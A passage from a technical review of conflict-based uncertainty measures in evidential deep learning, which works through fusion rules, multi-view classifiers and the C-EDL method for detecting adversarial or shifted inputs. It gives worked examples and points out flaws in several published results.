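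Later belief-function layers have mostly kept Dempster's rule. Sulc (2026), in *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers*, argues that the rule makes training unstable and proposes Yager's rule, which moves the conflict to the full set. In his network, the standard image encoder ResNet-18 computes the features, and three output layers (heads) each turn them into evidence and then into a mass function like that of EDL. The network combines the three mass functions and uses the resulting mass on the full set as its uncertainty score.

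The problem with Dempster's rule is that it divides by 1 − κ. Training adjusts a network according to the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each internal value, and the division makes this rate very large when κ is close to 1. For two sources that favour different classes, Sulc finds that the largest rate is 1.33 when κ is 0.25 and about 5,000 when κ is 0.9998. Under Yager's rule, the largest rate is 1 for any κ. Sulc attributes the growth to a term with (1 − κ)² in its denominator, but the numerator of that term can't exceed 1 − κ, so the growth is proportional to 1/(1 − κ), as his figures show.

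The usual remedy is to replace 1 − κ with a small constant, here 10⁻⁸, whenever it falls below that constant. This clamp keeps the numbers finite but has no meaning in terms of belief, and it hides the problem where the sources conflict most. Sulc also compared the gradients on 200 random pairs of mass functions, with an average κ of 0.75, and found them seven times larger under Dempster's rule. For his trained heads, the average κ was only 0.022 on CIFAR-10 and 0.144 on CIFAR-100. At those values, 1/(1 − κ) is 1.02 and 1.17, so the two rules hardly differ on a typical image.

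The detection results don't favour Yager's rule either. Sulc trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on seven kinds of shifted input from the OpenOOD benchmark: CIFAR-100, house numbers, textures, digits, clothing and two kinds of random noise. Each AUROC is an average over five training runs:

| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yager's rule | 94.3% | 0.860 | 0.055 |
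| Dempster's rule, with the clamp | 94.3% | 0.912 | 0.012 |
| Standard EDL | 94.0% | 0.895 | 0.031 |
| Energy score | 94.3% | 0.863 | 0.056 |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 94.2% | 0.954 | 0.002 |

The energy score, a simple function of the raw outputs of the Yager network's heads, did as well as the mass on the full set.

These AUROCs are for the mass on the full set. That mass includes the conflict only under Yager's rule, so none of them measures conflict by itself. If conflict between the heads were a good sign of a shifted input, Yager's rule should have given the higher AUROC, but it gave the lower one. This is only weak evidence against conflict, because the two networks were trained separately and the Yager results varied widely. Recording κ from the Dempster network and scoring it by itself would have been a cleaner test.

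Conflict between the heads seems to increase on images that people find ambiguous. Sulc used a version of the CIFAR-10 test set in which about 50 people had labelled each image. On the 10% of images with the most disagreement, the average mass on the full set was 0.044 under Yager's rule and 0.005 under Dempster's, so most of the Yager figure is probably conflict. Like dissonance, conflict would therefore cause false alarms in a tampering detector.

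The average κ is small because all three heads receive the same features from the same encoder, so they seldom disagree, and an attack on the encoder changes the input to all of them at once. Sulc also let the network learn a reliability for each head after the first, based on how much that head disagreed with the others. When he added strong noise to one head's features, the network gave that head the lowest reliability in all three runs, but the value was still 0.99995, too close to 1 to have any effect. He concludes that disagreement between heads on a shared encoder is too weak a signal, and that a fair test needs independent sources.

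## Taking the sources from several sensors or views

One way to make sources more independent is to give each its own network and input. A self-driving car, for example, may combine a camera with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Papers on the subject call each input a view, but they also use the word for each of several sets of features computed from a single photograph. Those sets are far less independent than inputs from two sensors.

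### Trusted multi-view classification

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Trusted Multi-View Classification*, proposed the design that many later evidential methods follow. Their method, TMC, works in four steps:

1. A separate network for each view outputs evidence for every class.
2. The evidence defines a Dirichlet distribution for that view, which gives a belief in each class and a vacuity.
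3. Dempster's rule combines the beliefs and vacuities of all the views.
4. The combined belief and vacuity convert back into evidence, which gives the final probabilities.

Training applies the EDL loss to the combined output and to each view separately, so every network has to produce a reasonable opinion on its own.

Each view assigns mass only to single classes and to the full set of classes, so Dempster's rule takes a reduced form. For two views with beliefs b and vacuities u,

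$$b_k=\frac{b_k^1b_k^2+b_k^1u^2+b_k^2u^1}{1-\kappa},\qquad u=\frac{u^1u^2}{1-\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\sum_{i\ne j}b_i^1b_j^2 .$$

With ten classes, a view needs only 11 numbers, while a general mass function needs 1,023.

### How fusion lowers uncertainty when views disagree

Dividing b by u cancels the factor 1 − κ. Converting the result back into evidence gives a simple formula for K classes:

$$e_k=e_k^1+e_k^2+\frac{e_k^1e_k^2}{K}.$$

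No term is negative, so the combined evidence is never less than the evidence from either view, and the vacuity never rises. With three classes, two views with evidence (27, 0, 0) and (0, 27, 0) each have a vacuity of 0.1, and κ between them is 0.81. The combined evidence is (27, 27, 0), with a vacuity of 0.053, so the reported uncertainty nearly halves even though the views contradict each other almost completely.

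The combined vacuity partly reflects conflict, because two views that both output (27, 0, 0) would bring it down to 0.01, compared with 0.053 for the contradictory pair. But two agreeing views with a vacuity of 0.3 each combine to 0.09, so a threshold on the combined vacuity would flag the weak agreement before the strong disagreement.

A plain confidence score does better here. The largest probability falls from 0.933 for each view to 0.491 for the combination, so a confidence threshold would detect this conflict. The threshold fails when one view has far more evidence than the other. If an attack makes the camera output (0, 300, 0) while the lidar still outputs (27, 0, 0), the combination gives the second class a probability of 0.912. An ordinary input with evidence (20, 0, 0) from one view and none from the other gives almost the same confidence, 0.913, but its κ is 0, while κ for the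 attacked input is 0.891.

Han and colleagues tested uncertainty by adding strong random noise to half of the test samples and plotting how its distribution changed. They didn't attack the views or test κ as a way to detect bad inputs. The AUROC values in their results, as high as 0.9997, measure how well the probabilities separate the classes, not how well the method detects such inputs.

### The conflictive degree

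Xu, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning*, object that a conflicting view should never make a system more certain. They imagine two observers, one of them colour-blind, who name the colours of balls drawn from a box. When a red ball comes out, one reports red and the other green. Someone who doesn't know which observer is colour-blind has no reason to be more certain after hearing both.

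Their method, ECML, measures disagreement by the conflictive degree. This is the distance between the two views' probability vectors, multiplied by the certainty of both:

$$c=\tfrac12\sum_k\big|p_k^1-p_k^2\big|\;(1-u^1)(1-u^2).$$

If one view outputs evidence (27, 0, 0) and a second outputs (0, 27, 0), their probabilities are (0.933, 0.033, 0.033) and (0.033, 0.933, 0.033). The distance between them is 0.9 and each view has a certainty of 0.9, so the conflictive degree is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. If the second view outputs only (0, 3, 0), its probabilities are (0.167, 0.667, 0.167) and its certainty is 0.5. The distance is then 0.767 and the conflictive degree is 0.767 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.345.

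Unlike κ, the conflictive degree is 0 between a source and its exact copy, even if the source splits its belief between two classes. It is also 0 between a certain source and an ignorant one, a pair that Jousselme's distance treats as opposed. However, weak evidence lowers the conflictive degree twice, first because vacuity brings the two probability vectors closer together and then because the certainties are lower. For two views that support different classes with equal vacuity u, the conflictive degree is (1 − u)³ and κ is (1 − u)². At a vacuity of 0.5, these are 0.125 and 0.25.

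ECML uses the conflictive degree only in training. Its loss is the sum of the EDL losses of the combined output and of each view, plus a weighted penalty on the average conflictive degree between views. Training uses only normal data, where the views belong together, so the penalty trains the networks to agree on ordinary inputs, which should reduce false alarms. But the penalty also falls when a network outputs less evidence, and only the EDL losses keep training from lowering it that way.

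ECML combines the views by averaging their evidence. The contradictory pair then gives (13.5, 13.5, 0), with a vacuity of 0.1, which satisfies the argument about the observers. But two views that both output (27, 0, 0) also give a vacuity of 0.1. Xu and colleagues prove that adding a view with higher vacuity raises the combined vacuity and adding one with lower vacuity reduces it. They present this as proof that conflict makes the combined output less reliable than the individual views, but the result holds whether or not the views agree.

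With more than two views, applying the averaging formula to one pair after another weights the views unequally. Three views, for example, get weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Averaging all the evidence at once avoids this.

### Tests on misaligned views

Xu and colleagues trained on normal data and then altered the test data in two ways. They added random noise to some views and replaced others with information from a different class. The second change creates the kind of conflict that a detector should find, because the replaced view may be perfectly clear and still belong to the wrong class. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, averaged over ten runs:

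| Dataset | Views | TMC, normal | TMC, altered | ECML, normal | ECML, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 6 | 98.5 | 92.8 | 99.4 | 94.4 |
| PIE (faces) | 3 | 91.9 | 61.7 | 94.7 | 84.0 |
| Scene15 (places) | 3 | 67.7 | 42.3 | 76.2 | 57.0 |
| CUB (birds) | 2 | 90.6 | 73.4 | 98.5 | 76.5 |
| HMDB (human actions) | 2 | 65.2 | 47.2 | 90.8 | 70.8 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 2 | 92.8 | 90.2 | 95.4 | 92.4 |

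ECML is more accurate than TMC throughout. Altering the data reduced its accuracy by fewer percentage points than TMC's on all three datasets with three or more views, but by more on all three datasets with two. A likely reason is that several intact views can outweigh one bad view, whereas with only two views nothing in the data shows which is wrong. The comparison is rough because ECML started from a higher accuracy.

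The experiments provide little evidence about detection. Xu and colleagues replaced the first of the six views in the digit data and plotted the conflictive degree between every pair of views, and the altered view stood out. They reported no AUROC or false-alarm rate. In a separate test on the bird data, ECML's uncertainty rose as they added stronger noise, but noise can raise uncertainty without any conflict.

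### Putting conflict into the combined uncertainty

A third rule makes the combined uncertainty depend on agreement. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Conflict-aware Evidential Framework for Reliable Sleep Stage Classification*, classify stages of sleep from brain activity (EEG) and eye movements (EOG). They point out that ECML combines two agreeing views with vacuities of 0.3 and 0.8 into one with 0.436, although a second opinion in agreement should add confidence. Their rule is

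$$C=1-\frac{\sum_k b_k^1b_k^2}{(1-u^1)(1-u^2)},\qquad u=C\,\frac{2u^1u^2}{u^1+u^2}+(1-C)\,u^1u^2 .$$

C is κ divided by the certainty of both views. When C is 1, the vacuity is the same as in ECML, and when C is 0 it is the product of the two vacuities, which is 0.24 in their example. The three rules give these vacuities for three classes:

| Evidence from the two views | TMC | ECML | Tian and colleagues |
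|---|---|---|---|
| (27, 0, 0) and (27, 0, 0) | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| (27, 0, 0) and (0, 27, 0) | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| (27, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 0) | 0.050 | 0.167 | 0.050 |
| (27, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0) | 0.091 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

Tian and colleagues' rule separates agreement from disagreement most clearly. But even when two views contradict each other, the combined vacuity is only as high as each view's own, so a detector still needs a separate conflict score.

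C is also a poor alarm on its own, because it does not depend on the amount of evidence. A view with evidence (0, 0.03, 0) provides almost no information, but C between it and a view with evidence (27, 0, 0) is 1. Adding the weak view raises the combined vacuity from 0.10 to 0.18.

A false alarm can also arise when one sensor can't distinguish all the classes, as in the sleep data. Tian and colleagues use eye movements only to separate waking, REM sleep and non-REM sleep, then divide the evidence for non-REM sleep equally among its three stages. Suppose the eye signal gives 27 units of evidence for non-REM sleep and the brain signal gives 27 for the second non-REM stage. Both can be right, yet C is 0.667 because two-thirds of the eye evidence went to the other two stages. Assigning the eye signal's mass to the set of three stages would give a κ of 0. A builder with sensors of different precision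 should therefore compute conflict before dividing any evidence.

### A deepfake detector with two views

*Divide and Conquer* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses conflict between two views to detect deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of faces). The semantic view captures what the face looks like, using features from the image encoder CLIP. The artifact view is meant to capture traces of the process that generated the image. A second network reconstructs the CLIP features as they would be for a typical face. The system takes the difference between the original and the reconstruction, then removes the part of it that points in the same direction as the CLIP features. Each view outputs evidence for "real" and "fake", and the detector combines the two exactly as TMC does, with κ as the conflict coefficient.

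The detector is good at recognising unfamiliar forgeries. After training on one collection of videos, it averaged an AUROC of 0.939 on six others, ranging from 0.882 to 0.993. The best earlier method averaged 0.923. On eight unseen types of manipulation, the detector averaged 0.976 and the best earlier method 0.958. These figures measure how well the detector's output ranks fake videos above real ones, which is the classification task itself. They don't measure whether conflict identifies inputs that the detector gets wrong.

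Kang and colleagues also removed parts of the system and measured the average AUROC on three datasets:

| Version | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic view only | 0.905 |
| Two semantic views | 0.917 |
| Artifact view without the removal step | 0.922 |
| Full system | 0.938 |

Most of the improvement over a single view therefore depends on having a second view that differs from the first. On one dataset, replacing Dempster's rule with a simple average of the beliefs reduced the AUROC from 0.977 to 0.961. Kang and colleagues credit this difference to the rule's handling of conflict. But κ cancels out of the combined evidence, and the rule also differs from averaging when the views agree. The comparison supports using Dempster's rule to combine these views, but it doesn't test conflict as a signal.

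They also argue that a contradiction between the views raises the uncertainty and so warns the user. But under their formula, combining two contradictory views gives a lower vacuity than either view has alone. In their plots, wrong answers do tend to have high uncertainty, and rejecting the most uncertain 10% of videos in one dataset raised accuracy. A builder could check how much of this comes from conflict by scoring the same videos with κ alone.

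The artifact features are at right angles to the semantic features, but this does not make the two views independent, because the system computes the artifact features from the semantic ones. For example, the vectors (x, y) and (−y, x) are at right angles, yet each completely determines the other. An attack that changes the CLIP features changes both views. Kang and colleagues tested compression, contrast changes and block distortions, but not adversarial attacks.

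### Attacks on one view

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks*, provide the most direct test of an attack on a single view. For each input, they attacked one randomly chosen view with projected gradient descent, which repeats small gradient steps while keeping the total change within a limit. They compared TMC and ECML with their own defence, RDML. The accuracies, in percent, were:

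| Dataset | TMC, clean | TMC, attacked | ECML, clean | ECML, attacked | RDML, clean | RDML, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | 91.9 | 17.8 | 93.7 | 41.6 | 97.8 | 89.0 |
| Scene15 | 67.7 | 18.2 | 73.2 | 6.7 | 74.4 | 48.7 |
| Leaves | 86.8 | 21.0 | 94.6 | 54.4 | 97.9 | 87.3 |
| Fashion | 95.4 | 31.3 | 95.2 | 18.3 | 99.0 | 91.2 |

TMC and ECML were vulnerable even when some of their views were not attacked. ECML's uncertainty on PIE was lower under attack than on clean data, so an alarm based on high uncertainty would have been more likely to flag clean inputs than attacked ones.

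An attack that inflates the evidence in one view would explain both results. Suppose two of three views output (27, 0, 0) and the attacked view outputs (0, 600, 0). Averaging gives (18, 200, 0), so the wrong class wins with a probability of 0.91, and the vacuity falls from 0.1 to 0.014. The conflict κ between the attacked view and either of the others is 0.896, which would easily expose the attack. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy and uncertainty but not conflict, so it is unknown whether their attack inflated the evidence in this way. Recording the evidence from each view would show whether it did.

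RDML does more to keep predictions correct under attack than to signal that an attack is happening. It trains on both clean and attacked data, penalises differences between the views' predictions, and is designed to find and repair altered features. On one dataset, its uncertainty stayed close to the clean level when only a few views were attacked and rose when more were attacked. The penalty also discourages the disagreement that a conflict detector looks for, so anyone adding such a detector to a hardened system should measure conflict again after the hardening.

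The attack on PIE is also artificial. PIE's three views are the pixel intensities and two sets of texture features from the same photograph of a face. Wang and colleagues altered one view directly, but someone who tampers with the photograph changes all three. High conflict in this experiment would therefore be weak evidence about attacks on real photographs.

### Attacks on cameras, lidar and radar

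With physical sensors, an attacker can reach one source and leave the others alone, but this doesn't guarantee conflict. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes an attack from 2022 that sends false signals only to the lidar. It compromised all eight perception algorithms in the test, including ones that combine lidar with a camera, and existing defences didn't detect it. A false reading can go undetected if the other sensor's data can't contradict it. For example, a single camera measures distance poorly, so false lidar points that place a car closer along the same line of sight may be consistent with the camera image.

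Other attacks fool several sensors at once. The survey also covers 3D-printed objects from 2021 that both camera and lidar failed to detect, and a 2024 study that used a single object to attack camera, lidar and radar. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on vehicle perception, concludes that researchers have studied single-sensor attacks well but attacks on the fusion step much less.

*Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan, 2026) simulated a coordinated attack on a camera and a lidar sensor. Infrared light makes the camera detect an object that doesn't exist, while false lidar signals produce a matching cluster of points in the same place. Because both sensors support the same wrong answer, fusion makes the system more confident in it. The conflict κ would be low, just as it is for a real object. Khan inserted the expected effects into the sensor data without building the attack hardware, so the study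 shows that the fusion step is vulnerable but not how hard the attack would be to carry out on a road.

### What separate sources add, and when they fail together

To avoid causing conflict, an attacker must make every source wrong in the same way. If an attack fools the camera 30% of the time and the lidar 30% of the time, and the two failures are independent, it fools both only 9% of the time. In the other 91% of cases, at least one sensor still supports the correct class. If the sensors always fail together, the attack fools both 30% of the time and never causes a conflict.

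Sources can fail together even if they share no hardware. Two networks that learned from the same mislabelled images may repeat the same mistakes. Networks with different designs can also share weaknesses that attackers can search for. The attack in *a method for enhancing the transferability of adversarial example* steers images towards weaknesses that several models have in common, and raised the average success rate against ensembles by 16%. Camera and lidar offer better protection than two networks that process the same photograph, because a change to the pixels doesn't alter the lidar data.

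Independent sources can raise false alarms on ordinary inputs. If two such sources are each wrong 5% of the time, exactly one is wrong on 9.5% of inputs, and each of those may raise an alarm. Weaker views make this much worse. In Han and colleagues' experiments on Scene15, an EDL network with the best single view was right on only 46% of images. If such networks are also confident, conflict will be common on unaltered photographs. Good views may differ too, because each captures something the other misses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* criticises fusion by Dempster's rule for assuming that views are consistent and overlooking such differences.

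A faulty sensor also causes conflict. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that damage to either the camera or the radar can make them disagree, so the disagreement alone doesn't identify the bad sensor. It recommends estimating each sensor's reliability separately and, if necessary, comparing current readings with predictions from earlier ones. Switching off a suspect view can reduce accuracy. In Han and colleagues' tests, removing one of three views lowered it by 2 to 8 points on PIE and by 3 to 12 on Scene15.

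With three or more views, a system can reduce the influence of the one that disagrees. *Robust Fuzzy Multi-view Learning under View Conflict* (2026) gives more weight to views with low uncertainty and little conflict with the others. This helps against one bad view, but if two of three views share a fault, the weighting favours them over the correct one. *Evidential Deep Partial Multi-View Classification With Discount Fusion* (2024) instead learns how much to discount the evidence from each view. A detector should calculate conflict before any discounting, because discounting one view in the contradictory pair by half lowers κ from 0.81 to 0.405, although the sensors disagree as much as before.

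Each pair of views also needs its own threshold. Liu (2025) observes in *Enhancing Testing Time Robustness for Trusted Multi View Classification in the Wild* that a view's estimated uncertainty depends strongly on its data and on how far its training has progressed. A κ of 0.5 may be routine between a camera and a lidar but very unusual between two cameras. A builder should also recalibrate a pair's threshold after retraining either network.

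## Taking the sources from altered copies of the same input

Many systems have only one input, such as a single photograph, and one trained network. A builder can get several sources by altering the photograph slightly, for example with a small rotation, and running the network on each altered copy. The rotation doesn't change what the photograph shows, so the network should give about the same answer for every copy. But an attack often depends on exact pixel values, which the rotation changes. If the attack works on some copies and fails on others, the network's outputs for those copies disagree.

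### Comparing predictions without evidence

The idea is older than its evidential version. In 2018 Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi published feature squeezing, a detector that compares an ordinary network's prediction on an image with its predictions on simplified versions of it. One simplification reduces the number of colour levels, and others smooth out small details. For each simplified version, the detector adds up the absolute differences between its probability vector and the original image's. It flags the image if the largest of these sums exceeds a threshold.

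The sum is twice the distance used in ECML's conflictive degree, so the two contradictory views in the ECML example would give 1.8 out of a maximum of 2. Feature squeezing needs only probabilities, so any evidential method based on altered copies should have to outperform it.

*Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations* (2019) applied the idea to a naval classifier with 15 classes. In software testing, a metamorphic relation is one that should hold between a program's outputs when its input changes in a known way. Here the relation is that a small shift or rotation shouldn't change the network's confidence much. Using 1,000 pairs of clean and attacked examples, the detector reached its best accuracy, 96.85%, with shifts, one of four kinds of change tested.

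### The C-EDL algorithm

Conflict-aware Evidential Deep Learning (C-EDL) extends the altered-copy approach to evidential networks. Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou designed it as an addition to a trained EDL network, so it requires no retraining (*Robust Adversarial Quantification via Conflict-Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, 2026). The formulas and proof below are from the preprint, *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution* (2025).

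C-EDL first makes T copies of the input, altering each in ways that preserve the true label. For handwritten digits, it combines rotations of up to 15 degrees, shifts of up to 2 pixels and weak random noise. The network then processes each copy separately, producing T sets of Dirichlet parameters, α⁽¹⁾ to α⁽ᵀ⁾. As before, each parameter is 1 plus the evidence for a class.

The conflict score has two parts. Within-class variation measures how much the parameter for each class changes from copy to copy. It divides the standard deviation σ by the mean μ for each class, then averages over the K classes:

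$$C_{\text{within}}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sigma\big(\alpha_k^{(1)},\dots,\alpha_k^{(T)}\big)}{\mu\big(\alpha_k^{(1)},\dots,\alpha_k^{(T)}\big)+\epsilon}.$$

The small constant ε only guards against division by zero. Between-class competition looks at each copy separately and measures how evenly its parameters support different classes:

$$C_{\text{between}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-\exp\left(-\beta\sum_{k<j}\left(2\cdot\frac{\min(\alpha_k^{(t)},\alpha_j^{(t)})}{\max(\alpha_k^{(t)},\alpha_j^{(t)})}\cdot\frac{\min(\alpha_k^{(t)},\alpha_j^{(t)})}{S^{(t)}}\right)^{2}\right)\right].$$

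S⁽ᵗ⁾ is the Dirichlet strength of copy t, and β controls how quickly the term approaches 1. C-EDL merges the two parts into one score,

$$C=C_{\text{between}}+C_{\text{within}}-C_{\text{between}}\,C_{\text{within}}-\lambda\,(C_{\text{between}}-C_{\text{within}})^2,$$

where λ sets a penalty for cases in which one part is much larger than the other. It then averages the parameters over the copies and shrinks the averages:

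$$\bar\alpha_k=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_k^{(t)},\qquad \tilde\alpha_k=\bar\alpha_k\,e^{-\delta C}.$$

A larger δ shrinks the parameters more. The final strength, beliefs, vacuity and probabilities are then computed from the shrunken parameters with the usual EDL formulas. All the parameters shrink by the same factor, so the probabilities and the predicted class are the same as with the plain average.

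Finally, the system abstains if the result is too uncertain. Barker and colleagues try three scores for this decision. Total evidence is the sum of the parameters, and the system abstains when it falls below a threshold. Differential entropy measures how widely the Dirichlet distribution spreads, and mutual information measures the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the class probabilities. The system abstains when either of these is above a threshold, depending on which score it uses. Barker and colleagues choose the threshold on validation images from both the ordinary and the shifted dataset. A builder who doesn't know what shifted inputs to expect would have to set it from ordinary inputs alone.

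The settings are:

| Setting | Role | Value in the main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| T | Number of copies | 5 |
| β | Sharpness of between-class competition | 1.5 |
| λ | Penalty for unequal parts | 0.5 |
| δ | Strength of the shrinking | 1 |

With λ = 0.5, the formula for C simplifies to a sum in which each part contributes separately:

$$C=\Big(C_{\text{between}}-\tfrac12C_{\text{between}}^2\Big)+\Big(C_{\text{within}}-\tfrac12C_{\text{within}}^2\Big).$$

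Each part adds at most 0.5, which it reaches at a value of 1.

### Two copies that contradict each other

Suppose there are three classes, a, b and c, and two copies with parameters (28, 1, 1) and (1, 28, 1). The first copy has 27 units of evidence for class a, and the second has 27 for class b. The parameter for class a has a mean of 14.5 and a standard deviation of 13.5, so the ratio of standard deviation to mean is 0.931. Class b has the same ratio, and class c has a ratio of 0 because its parameter doesn't change. Within-class variation is therefore (0.931 + 0.931 + 0)/3, or 0.62.

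Between-class competition is only 0.007 because each copy on its own clearly favours one class, and this part of the measure doesn't compare one copy with another. Despite its name, it can't detect a contradiction between copies, so only within-class variation can do that here.

C is 0.435, and the shrinking multiplies every parameter by 0.647. The averages (14.5, 14.5, 1) become (9.39, 9.39, 0.65). The strength falls from 30 to 19.4, and the vacuity rises from 0.1 to 0.154.

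How much the shrinking adds to detection depends on the abstention score. Averaging leaves the total evidence at 30, so a threshold on total evidence can detect this contradiction only because of the shrinking. Differential entropy is −4.80 for either copy alone, −3.41 after averaging and −3.27 after shrinking. Most of the increase comes from averaging, which spreads the evidence over two classes, and shrinking by the conflict score C adds only about a tenth. Measuring what C contributes requires a comparison with the version that averages without shrinking, which Barker and colleagues call EDL++.

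### Missing evidence and conflicting evidence get the same score

The formula for between-class competition depends only on the predicted probabilities, because multiplying every parameter in a copy by the same number leaves both fractions unchanged. The result is 0.865 both for parameters of (1, 1, 1), which represent no evidence, and for (21, 21, 21), which represent 20 units of evidence for each class. This doesn't match the description by Barker and colleagues, who say between-class competition is high when a network supports several classes with high evidence.

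If the copies agree, within-class variation is 0 in both cases, so C can't distinguish them either. The final strength still differs because the averaged parameters differ, but a builder who recorded only C as a measure of conflict would misread many unfamiliar inputs.

The following table compares C with the conflict mass κ for two copies and three classes:

| Parameters of the two copies | Within-class variation | Between-class competition | C | κ |
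|---|---|---|---|---|
| (28, 1, 1) and (28, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0 |
| (28, 1, 1) and (1, 28, 1) | 0.621 | 0.007 | 0.435 | 0.81 |
| (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.865 | 0.491 | 0 |
| (21, 21, 21) and (21, 21, 21) | 0 | 0.865 | 0.491 | 0.605 |
| (28, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1) | 0.310 | 0.436 | 0.603 | 0 |

The pair in direct contradiction has a lower C than the pair in which neither copy contains evidence. The last pair has the highest C, although one copy has lost its evidence and doesn't contradict the other. This may be acceptable for an alarm that should catch both attacked and unfamiliar inputs, since the last four pairs all deserve some suspicion. But C then measures instability and ambiguity in general, and a high value isn't evidence of disagreement.

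Within-class variation also responds to changes that hardly matter, because it gives every class equal weight and measures each change relative to that class's own mean. If the copies have parameters of (101, 1, 1) and (101, 2, 1), the probability of the leading class falls only from 0.981 to 0.971, but the doubling of the second class's parameter raises C to 0.105.

### The number of classes changes the score

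A trained network always assigns almost no evidence to some classes. Their parameters are all close to 1, so any two of these classes look evenly matched. Each such pair adds little to between-class competition, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of classes. When all the evidence supports one class, there is 1 such pair among three classes, 36 among ten and 5,050 among 102.

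The proof in Barker and colleagues' preprint omits these pairs. They count only the pairs that include the favoured class and conclude that competition falls with the fourth power of that class's parameter. This is right for two classes, but with more, the pairs of empty classes dominate and competition falls only with the square of the strength.

The consequences are large for small amounts of evidence. Here is C for two copies with 27 units of evidence each, either for the same class or for different ones:

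| Classes | C when the copies agree | C when they contradict each other |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.435 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.304 |
| 102 | 0.487 | 0.505 |

Barker and colleagues use the Oxford Flowers dataset, which has 102 classes. With that many classes, a complete contradiction between the copies hardly changes C. Between-class competition is already high when the copies agree, and within-class variation is only 0.018 when they contradict each other, because 100 of the 102 classes don't vary.

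Stronger evidence lowers the competition score, C, for agreeing copies. When only one class has evidence, C falls below 0.01 at a strength of about 147 with ten classes and about 1,740 with 102. Digit networks can easily produce strong enough evidence. Barker and colleagues show three digits with a C of 0.001 or less, which implies strengths of several hundred, and a picture of a coat with a C of 0.341. Before using C on a dataset with many classes, a builder should check its value on confident, correctly classified inputs.

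### When more disagreement lowers the score

Barker and colleagues state a theorem that C is greater than 0 and at most 1, that it approaches 0 only when all copies have identical parameters concentrated on one class, and that it never falls when either of its parts rises, as long as λ is at most 0.5. The first and third claims rely on both parts being at most 1.

This limit holds for between-class competition. For within-class variation, the proof relies on the incorrect claim, presented as well known, that the ratio of standard deviation to mean lies between 0 and 1 for positive numbers. For T positive numbers, the ratio can approach √(T − 1), which is 1 for two copies but 2 for the five copies in the main experiments.

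With five classes, five copies disagree almost as strongly as they can when each has a parameter of 101 for a different class and 1 for the rest. Each class then has one parameter of 101 and four of 1. Their mean is 21 and their standard deviation is 40, so within-class variation is 40/21, or 1.90. κ between any two copies is 0.907.

C should be close to its maximum, but it is only 0.094 because the contribution of within-class variation, C_within − ½C_within², peaks when C_within is 1 and falls to 0 when it is 2. The shrinking therefore removes only 9% of the strength, and the vacuity is 0.052, about the same as for a single confident copy. A threshold on total evidence would probably accept this input. Differential entropy would do better, because averaging alone raises it from −14.6 to −7.7.

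The choice of standard deviation can make the result worse. The figures above were calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by T, but some software, including PyTorch, divides by T − 1 by default. Within-class variation is then 2.13, C is −0.135, and the formula increases the evidence by 14% in response to the disagreement.

This reversal mainly threatens problems with few classes. If the same five copies disagree about ten classes, half of the classes don't vary, and the average drops to 0.95, just inside the claimed limit. A simple repair is to divide within-class variation by √(T − 1), its largest possible value when the standard deviation divides by T. In the five-class example it becomes 0.952 and C rises to 0.502. The claim that C never falls when a part rises then holds too. (The proof also has a sign error in one derivative, but the correct derivative supports the same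 conclusion when both parts are at most 1.)

Even with the repair, C doesn't rank every disagreement sensibly. Suppose five copies have the parameters from the earlier three-class example. If one copy favours b and four favour a, within-class variation is 0.72. If two favour b and three favour a, it is only 0.63, although the copies are more divided. Variation is higher with a single copy favouring b because class b then has a small mean, which makes its ratio large. The average κ over all ten pairs of copies ranks the two cases correctly, with 0.324 for the first and 0.486 for the second. Calculating it requires no further runs of the network.

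### Shrinking below no evidence

An EDL parameter of 1 means that there is no evidence for that class, so the parameter should never fall below 1. C-EDL shrinks the whole parameter, including the added 1. C is always above 0 when the theorem holds, so any class with no evidence gets a parameter below 1 and a negative belief. In the two-copy example, class c gets a belief of (0.647 − 1)/19.4, or −0.018.

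For an input with no evidence for any class, the parameters shrink from (1, 1, 1) to (0.612, 0.612, 0.612). Each belief is then −0.211, and the vacuity is 1.63. The values of a mass function must lie between 0 and 1, so these outputs are not mass functions, and a program can't safely pass them to Dempster's rule or calculate κ from them.

The shrinking can also distort the abstention score. Differential entropy is highest when all the parameters equal 1. When they fall below 1, the Dirichlet distribution concentrates near the extremes, where one class has nearly all the probability, and its entropy falls. For the input with no evidence, shrinking lowers the entropy from −0.69 to about −0.9, so the input looks slightly more certain. The system would still abstain at any reasonable threshold, but its ranking of the most uncertain inputs can change.

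A builder can avoid all three problems by shrinking only the evidence:

$$\tilde\alpha_k=1+(\bar\alpha_k-1)\,e^{-\delta C}.$$

The two-copy example then ends with parameters (9.74, 9.74, 1). No belief is negative, and differential entropy rises to −2.86 instead of to −3.27, so the conflict score has more effect on the decision to abstain. The predicted class stays the same, but the probabilities move slightly towards one third. Barker and colleagues chose to shrink the whole parameter because that leaves the probabilities unchanged. Their experiments don't cover this alternative, so anyone adopting it has to choose the threshold again.

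### Choosing the copies

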